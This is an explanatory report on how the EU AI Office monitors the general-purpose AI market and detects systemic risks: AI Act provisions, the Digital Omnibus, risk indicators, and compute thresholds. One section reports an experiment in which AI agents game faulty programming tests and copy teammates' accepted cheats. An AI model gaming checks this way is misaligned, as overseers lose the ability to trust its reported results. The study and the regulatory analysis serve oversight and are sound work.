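# How a regulator monitors the AI market and detects emerging systemic risks

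## What the regulator must monitor and the law behind it

To monitor the artificial intelligence (AI) market, a public authority continuously tracks which AI models exist, what they can do, who relies on them and what goes wrong with them. In the European Union, the legal basis for this work is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which puts the European Commission in charge of supervising the companies behind the most versatile models. The Commission's AI Office does the day-to-day supervision. The rules on those models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

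### Checking compliance and watching the field

"Monitoring" can mean checking compliance or watching the field. When the AI Office checks compliance, it examines whether a particular company has followed a rule, such as a requirement to document its model, assess the risks or report incidents. The inquiry ends in a finding for or against the company. When the Office watches the field, it isn't investigating a particular company and often has no rule to apply. It might learn that hospitals in several countries have come to depend on one small firm's model, or that new models can do something nobody thought to test. Every company involved may have obeyed the law, and the right response may be a new rule.

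The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) lists the Office's monitoring tasks separately. Under Article 3, the Office monitors how the rules on general-purpose models work in practice and investigates possible infringements. The same article also gives it the task of "monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks" from those models, so checking for known risks is not enough. Under Article 2, it must also "monitor the evolution of AI markets and technologies".

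### The terms

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text. Article 3(63) of that text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different systems.

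A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, for payment or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when it is first made available in the Union through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application, so a company that serves European customers is a provider even if it is American or Chinese.

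*General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission's official Q&A, interprets the Act as letting the regulator learn about some models before they launch, even though the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends, and the AI Office expects talks with the providers of the most capable models to start early in development. The Commission also treats a model with systemic risk as being on the market if its provider puts it into service internally, in its own system. But "putting into service" means use in the Union, so a company that runs such a model only in its offices elsewhere, and never offers it in Europe, appears to fall outside the Act.

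Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and their customers. The European Commission's examples include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and difficulty keeping control of autonomous models.

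High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold moves as those models improve. A model can drop below it without changing, because newer models have overtaken it, and nobody can tell which side a model falls on without knowing what the others can do. Monitoring the field is therefore partly a precondition for checking compliance, although the two tasks look separate in the 2024 Decision.

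The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also differs from the one in finance, where the term usually means that the failure of one institution brings down others. A bank supervisor would worry if a thousand firms all depended on one mediocre model, but that risk fits the Act's definition poorly because it does not come from exceptional capabilities. However, Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, and the Commission's questions and answers list reach as one way a less advanced model might qualify.

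Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The Act uses it as a stand-in for capability and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they meet their duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a provider meets those duties.

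### The provisions

The legal basis for monitoring lies scattered across one Commission decision and several parts of the Act:

- The Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 creates the AI Office and contains the duty to watch markets, technologies and unforeseen risks.
- Article 51, which the Commission publishes in consolidated form as European Commission's *Article 51*, sets the conditions under which a model counts as having systemic risk, and obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art.
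- Article 52 obliges a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model has high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that it will; the law firm text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* also has the Commission's power to designate a model that nobody notified.
- Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating further models, among them capability evaluations and the number of users.
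- Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply, including whether they keep to the Code of Practice.
- Article 90, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, lets the panel of independent experts send the Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model.
- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
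- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine providers of general-purpose models.
- Article 112 obliges the Commission to review the Act. It must check the list of high-risk uses every year, and it reports regularly to the European Parliament and the Council, as the European Commission (2025) explains.

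Most of these provisions allow the regulator to act but do not require it to. Its firm obligations are in the 2024 Decision and in Articles 51 and 112. Article 51 also contains an implied obligation, because the Commission cannot keep a threshold in line with the state of the art unless somebody measures the state of the art.

The powers to compel information are also mainly for checking compliance. Article 91 covers the documentation that providers must keep and whatever else the Commission needs to assess whether a provider complies, but general interest in the market is not a ground for a request. However, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks, and an evaluation under Article 92 can examine a systemic risk even when no breach is suspected. The Office's right to demand information for monitoring is still much narrower than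 its wide mandate to monitor the field, so it will probably have to rely on public data and voluntary cooperation for much of what it wants to know about customers and dependence.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act's first substantive amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment left Articles 51, 52, 88 to 94, 101 and 112 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Office therefore has the same powers over models as in the 2024 text, but its remit over systems has grown.

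Article 75 now makes the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same corporate group developed both. Previously, this applied only when the same provider had developed both, so a group could have avoided the Office's supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in different subsidiaries. The Office also takes over supervision of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, a category from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

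For the systems in its remit, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices product safety. Its officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, and order a company to give them access to its system and retain data. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents directly to the Office. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so few such reports are likely before then.

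This lets the Office examine the model and the product together, which matters because many problems with a model appear only in use. However, the European Parliament and Council allowed the Office to use information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to a recital, authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission's platform supervisors may therefore know things about a chatbot that the AI Office cannot use against its provider without the provider's consent.

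The Omnibus also removed the Commission's option to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the providers' duties and publishes the assessment. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but it sets no amount and the funding is subject to the normal budget procedure.

### The bodies

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency, and under Article 3(47) every reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, of which one deals with AI safety and others with robotics, health or innovation. The 2024 Decision also charges the Office with speeding up the use of trustworthy AI and supporting European competitiveness. These duties bring it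 close to the companies it needs to understand. They also mean that a public warning about a popular model works against another of its goals, and an outside source of warnings is useful for that reason alone.

The scientific panel alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on classification and evaluation methods. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, with 60 independent experts who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. According to the European Commission, most of them work in academia, and their fields include capability evaluation, offensive cyber risks and the measurement of compute. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on how far models can still be monitored, and on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Discussing these topics was part of monitoring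 the field and did not require anyone to suspect a particular provider of a breach.

The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates national authorities and advises on policy. The Commission must inform the Board before using its powers in response to a qualified alert. National authorities supervise most AI systems, so they are often better placed than the Commission to notice a problem at a local hospital or employer. If one of them suspects an infringement in an area the AI Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is long enough for a new model to replace the suspect one.

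The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, supplies research. The Commission drew on it to address what counts as a general-purpose model and how to decide which of these models pose systemic risk. The rest of the regime depends on these two questions. The 2024 Decision also names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Joint Research Centre, as the Office's partner in testing models.

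### From the Decision to enforcement

- 24 January 2024: the Commission adopts the Decision that creates the AI Office. It takes effect on 21 February.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, with its parts applying in stages, as the European Commission sets out.
- February 2025: the first eight prohibitions apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.
- 7 March 2025: the Commission adopts the rules for the scientific panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).
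- July 2025: the Code of Practice appears, about two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models begin.
- November 2025: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators reach a political agreement on 7 May 2026.
- June 2026: the Commission appoints the scientific panel.
- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus enters into force.
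- 2 August 2026: enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models begin. The Office's new powers over systems start the same day, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The Office thus had a duty to monitor the market for almost two and a half years before it could compel a provider to give it information. Coverage is still incomplete because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

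## Choosing the risks and the indicators

The AI Office must watch for unforeseen risks, but nobody can measure them directly. Its staff have to decide which harms matter, work out how each could come about, and choose indicators that would change as the harm developed. Which harms matter depends partly on what "systemic risk" should mean, which is disputed.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The EU regulation that established the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial stability, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares this with the AI Act's definition. It also cites a widely used academic definition by Kaufman and Scott, about "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns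 in individual parts", which came out of research on the bank runs of the 1930s. A supervisor who thinks this way measures connections, such as which banks lend to each other. Under the AI Act, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a regulator starts by measuring the model.

Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition is too narrow because of the word "specific". They conclude, against their own preference, that a risk probably counts as systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than older models do. Help with biological weapons would qualify if a new model gave attackers much more of it, but a severe danger that is about the same in old and new models would not. One of their examples is "nudification", the creation of fake nude pictures of real people, which people already do with image models well behind the frontier.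 Hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, fits the definition even less well. In one study they cite, the rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4, although readers may be more likely to believe a better-written falsehood.

They propose looking for systemic risk in four places: a single model that everyone depends on, several models that fail together, a model inside a large platform that amplifies the model's output, and a model inside an institution such as a police force or a bank. They also say current law does not address the risk from interactions between many AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision). Testing one model at a time could easily miss this risk too.

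There is a decent case for keeping the list narrow, and Hacker and colleagues concede much of it. Lawmakers may want to spare small companies a heavy burden, give every company a clear line, and direct enforcement staff to the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues only ask that the Act state these reasons openly and stop excluding other risks by definition. They also report criticism of the Digital Services Act, which has an open-ended list of systemic risks but no definition. Critics say this leaves the meaning to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. A company that faces fines can fairly expect to know what it should measure. The AI Office also has one unit for AI safety, which could examine forty risks only superficially.

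Other jurisdictions define the risks differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the EU Act with SB 53, California's law on frontier models. SB 53 attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU rules, so a regulator can't simply add a count of Californian reports to a European indicator. The comparison also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. A spreading failure might first appear as a series of such incidents.

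Much of the dispute over the definition matters less for monitoring than it seems. The definition limits which models the Office can place under the stricter duties, but the Office has a wider duty to monitor the field. It can therefore keep a short list for enforcement and a longer one for monitoring.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments can help determine whether it is enough to measure models one at a time. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

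Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Agents were honest if they failed the test or reported it, and cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

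| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

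Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but it stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

All the figures in the table come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat also raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The findings are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

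Still, a test of each model alone would have missed most of this cheating. Evaluators may be able to catch some of it by changing an ordinary test of one agent. They could add a sentence saying that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests, or plant a record of a teammate's cheat. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. The network results are harder to reproduce in a test of one agent, because they depend on who sees whose work and whether anyone posts a warning. To measure that risk, a regulator would need to know how companies connect their agents.

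The study found contagious cheating in GPT-4.1 and in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so the effect is hardly specific to the most advanced models. Under the reading of the Act's definition that Hacker and colleagues think most likely, it would therefore probably not be a systemic risk, however much damage it did.

### Four specified risks and the pathways to them

The Code of Practice has a short list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers who sign its safety chapter must always consider four specified risks:

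- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model makes attacks with such weapons easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer modify a model or shut it down.
- Cyber offence: a model enables advanced cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model persuades or deceives populations or decision-makers strategically.

Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code lists collusion or conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can give rise to a risk, so it at least partly covers interactions between agents. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this wider search will matter much in practice and expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four specified risks.

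The four risks are a sensible core for the Office to monitor, if only because signatories must already report to it on them. It could then add a few indicators for risks that spread, such as the share of agents that copy a planted cheat.

Once a regulator has listed a risk, it still has to find something it can measure. Signatories have to write scenarios for each systemic risk and base their risk modelling on them, and the regulator can use the same method. Its staff write down, in order, what would have to happen between a model's release and the harm. At each step, they ask who would notice something and what they would notice. If nobody would notice anything at some step, the Office knows it needs a new source of data there.

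### Cyber offence and the PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The press called the flaws PHP2Shell, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. AI mostly helped the defenders, but an attacker could use the same skill, so the case serves as a test of the method.

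1. A model becomes able to find serious flaws in common software. Capability tests should pick this up, and so should the credits in security researchers' reports. OpenAI said that the firm Calif had used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the PHP flaws, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026).
2. An attacker gets access to such a model, or learns of a flaw that someone else has found. A provider might spot the misuse in its logs. If the attacker has downloaded an open model and runs it privately, probably nobody will. News of a flaw is easier to see: PHP's public warning came a day before the fixes, as eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) shows.
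3. The attacker tries to exploit the flaw. Cloud companies and researchers who run decoy servers can log the attempts. Amazon recorded one on 17 October, four days before the fixes, but could not tell whether it would work on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).
4. Servers stay vulnerable because their owners have not installed the fix. Internet scans can estimate how many. The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to make an inventory of their PHP systems and patch at once, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026).
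5. Services fail, or attackers steal data. Outages are public, and incident reports follow. The Wikimedia Foundation took supporting services offline until it could patch safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Amazon's log makes that less certain. Someone may have discovered a flaw independently or heard about it early, or the attempt may have been harmless. AI's share of the credit is also unclear, because Constantin's headline credits it with both flaws, while OpenAI's statement about Calif covers one. An indicator that counted "critical flaws found by AI" would have gone up by one or two, depending on which announcement an official read.

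Finding a flaw is also ambiguous, since it is good news if a defender finds it and bad news if an attacker does. Attempted attacks, the third step, are a promising indicator because they are less ambiguous and still come before most of the damage.

### The indicator sheet

Each indicator needs a written sheet. Without one, two officials will count differently, and nobody will know what to do when the number changes. Seven fields are enough: what the Office measures, the source, the frequency, the delay, how someone could game the number, the threshold, and the action the Office takes when the number crosses it.

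People tend to forget the delay between an event and the moment the regulator learns of it. A monthly figure that arrives three months late is no help against a flaw that attackers can use within days. The threshold and the action belong on the sheet from the start, because an official who sets the threshold after seeing the number will be tempted to choose one that the number doesn't quite reach.

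Here is a sheet for the PHP example. Its numbers are illustrative, and the Office would need to check them against several years of past flaws.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the Office measures | Days from the release of a fix to the first logged attempt to exploit the flaw, for flaws that score 9 or more in software on a fixed list of widely used programs. A negative number means that the attempt came first. |
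| Source | Release notes for the fix; logs from cloud companies, decoy servers and cybersecurity agencies for the attempt |
| Frequency | One entry per flaw, with a monthly review of the last ten |
| Delay | About a week if companies share their logs, months if they only publish yearly reports |
| How someone could game it | A security company counts harmless scans as attacks. A software maker scores a flaw at 8.9 to keep it off the list. |
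| Threshold | Negative numbers for three of the last ten flaws |
| Action | Within two weeks, the cyber team tests the leading models on those flaws and asks providers whether their logs show anyone working on them. |

The entry for PHP would be minus 4, but it would be minus 33 if counted from 19 November, when PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of them an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The sheet needs a rule for such cases, and officials will mostly discover which rules are missing by filling it in for real cases.

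The indicator can't show that AI was involved either. Attackers sometimes exploited flaws ahead of the fix long before language models existed. A run of negative numbers is only a reason to look closer, so the action on the sheet is modest.

### Leading, lagging and spoiled indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. In the cyber example, scores on capability tests might rise months before the harm and attempted attacks days before, while incident reports lag. Leading indicators give the regulator more time to act, but they can raise false alarms. Models can get much better at finding flaws without any wave of attacks, for example, because defenders use them too. Incident counts are closer to what the regulator cares about, but they arrive late and depend on what people report.

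The value of a lagging indicator depends on the harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly, such as effects on jobs and education, and testing before release for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse. The Office should not rely on counting biological attacks to find out whether a model helps people carry them out, because the count rises only after an attack. For most other risks, it should use both leading and lagging indicators, because over the years the lagging indicator shows whether the leading one predicted the harm.

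Indicators also become less reliable once companies know that a regulator judges them by a number. They then have a reason to improve the number by the easiest means, and it becomes a worse measure of what it was meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If a high score on a published test of dangerous skills brings extra duties, a company can train its model to refuse questions in that format and leave the skills intact. Training compute has a similar weakness, since a company can stop just short of 10^25 FLOP or get the same capability from less computation. Hacker and colleagues note that progress in reinforcement learning and computing efficiency had already put that threshold in doubt. Vaid's agents behaved much like these companies when they learned how the check worked.

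Vaid suggests that a system should accept work only after the work passes hidden tests, and a regulator can do something similar by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. It can also compare a company's figures with data the company doesn't control, such as Amazon's attack logs. But a company cannot properly contest a score on a test it has never seen, so fines should probably be based on published criteria, while the Office keeps its hidden tests for monitoring the field. The published measures will stop being useful sooner, so the Office will need to replace them more often.

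### Measuring governments instead of risks

The World Internet Conference's report, written by a mainly Chinese group of research institutions, has a much larger indicator scheme than anything proposed here. It covers 24 countries and has 22 indicators in six areas, broken down into 130 yes-or-no questions. The scheme measures how well prepared countries are, not how dangerous AI has become. For example, the risk-monitoring indicator includes questions about whether an official body is responsible for monitoring, whether it regularly publishes risk reports and whether it has issued warnings since 2024. About two-thirds of the countries reached the top two of five tiers on that indicator, but only about a quarter did so for reporting incidents and near misses.

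Some of the method is worth copying. Every question has a named type of source, and an answer of "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence. Passing a rule does not count as implementing it. A country's tier depends on meeting set conditions, not on a weighted total, so a country cannot make up for missing enforcement by publishing many strategy papers.

Judged against the seven fields of the indicator sheet, the scheme handles sources and thresholds well. But it attaches no action to a low tier, and a yearly report is too slow for problems like the PHP flaws. It would also be fairly easy to game, because a government can earn a "yes" for publishing regular risk reports even if the reports are poor. The AI Office could use the questions once a year to check its own arrangements, but a country could answer "yes" to all 130 even as the models on its market became more dangerous.

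## Keeping a list of the models and companies in scope

The AI Office can apply an indicator only to models it knows about. Article 52(6) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. For its own work, the Office needs a longer list that also covers models just below the threshold, models still in training and the companies behind them.

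The AI Office evidently has at least part of such a list. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and put extra questions to the providers of models with systemic risk. In September, however, Cornelißen (2026), citing the German news site heise, reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

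### Two compute thresholds

The Office uses training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose and, if so, whether the stricter duties apply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Companies typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. However, a model that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can fall under them with less than 10^23.

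A regulator could also test for versatility directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a method in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. They would score a model in four areas (attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning) and combine the scores into one measure of generality. The result depends heavily on the type of average used. If a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, is only 0.3. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of average and the pass mark to the regulator.

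Their test is closer to the legal definition than a count of arithmetic operations (compute), but someone has to run it on a model that already exists. The Commission preferred compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and it left open whether to use benchmarks later.

The Act sets the threshold for the stricter duties at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. In early 2025, the European Commission estimated that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros, which kept most universities and small firms well below the threshold.

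### Notification, objection and designation

Providers are mostly responsible for identifying which models belong on the list. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, in which the model learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing its method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute. The Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's life, so an update can push an old model over the threshold.

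It is a little unclear exactly when the two weeks begin. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another Joint Research Centre study, that a company should notify when it commits the resources for pre-training. They also want the rules to explain how certain a company must be that it will pass the threshold. Contracts and budgets record commitments of resources, so their trigger would be easier to check afterward than what a company expected.

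A provider can object in its notification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to leave off the list, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk the safeguards are meant to control. If the Commission accepts the objection, the stricter duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

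The Commission can also put a model on the list by designating it. If the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, but the duties then start only when it informs the provider. The Annex XIII criteria for designating such a model include wide reach, which is presumed once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

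### Estimating compute from public facts

If a provider miscounts or keeps quiet, its model won't appear on the list unless somebody else does the sum. For a language model that uses all its parameters all the time, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

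Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above the threshold. But suppose the company has published only the number of parameters, and an official's guess about the tokens could be off by a factor of two. The compute could then be anywhere from 6 × 10^24 FLOP with 5 trillion tokens, well below the threshold, to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP with 20 trillion, well above it. The model crosses the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens, so the official can only write down "probably above, ask the company".

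The other method is to count hardware. The official multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and reaches half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days. This method is useful when a company has publicised details of its data centre but not of its training data.

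The guidelines allow providers an error of 30% even when they calculate their own compute. A company that calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, and therefore doesn't notify, may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25.

#### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, P must be the number of active parameters, since the idle ones need hardly any computation. Suppose a company announces a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Someone who used the total parameter count would get 9 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly accuse the company of hiding a model at nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues list complex architectures among the difficulties of estimation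 and see a need for standard methods.

#### Training by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning makes the public compute figures even less reliable. In this stage, the model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six.

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on only 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If the model then generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 1 trillion of them, this adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. An outsider who knew only the number of pre-training tokens would leave the model off the list.

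The guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but they tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For synthetic training data that a company keeps private, this includes the compute used to generate samples it throws away. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for tests, for failed experiments and for a separate model that grades the attempts.

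### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It believes another 22 are below that threshold but can't rule out that they exceed it. The newest models in this count date from about mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. The 33 models come from a dozen companies, and only one of them, Mistral, is based in the EU.

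The estimates vary a lot in quality, and Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 as high-precision. These five show the range:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The company published the figure |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
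| o1 | None | The model it probably builds on, and OpenAI's computing resources |

Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. In tests on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with an uncertainty range that reached a factor of five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still be above the threshold if its estimate were 2.2 times too high, but not if it were five times too high. The method is also unreliable for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the database depends on what companies and researchers make public. The AI Office can demand the missing figures, so its list should be much better.

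No official count is comparable to Epoch AI's. In early 2025, the Commission wrote only that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028.

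### Whether the threshold should move

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law, but it appears not to have done so. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold in July. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews, with ongoing assessment by regulators and expert groups, so that a change would not depend on someone finding the time.

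Part of the difficulty is that the threshold covers some outdated models and misses some capable ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, is above it but is no longer among the most advanced models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude GPT-4, but of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain. Capable models that needed little compute already fall below the current threshold, and more of them would fall below a higher one.

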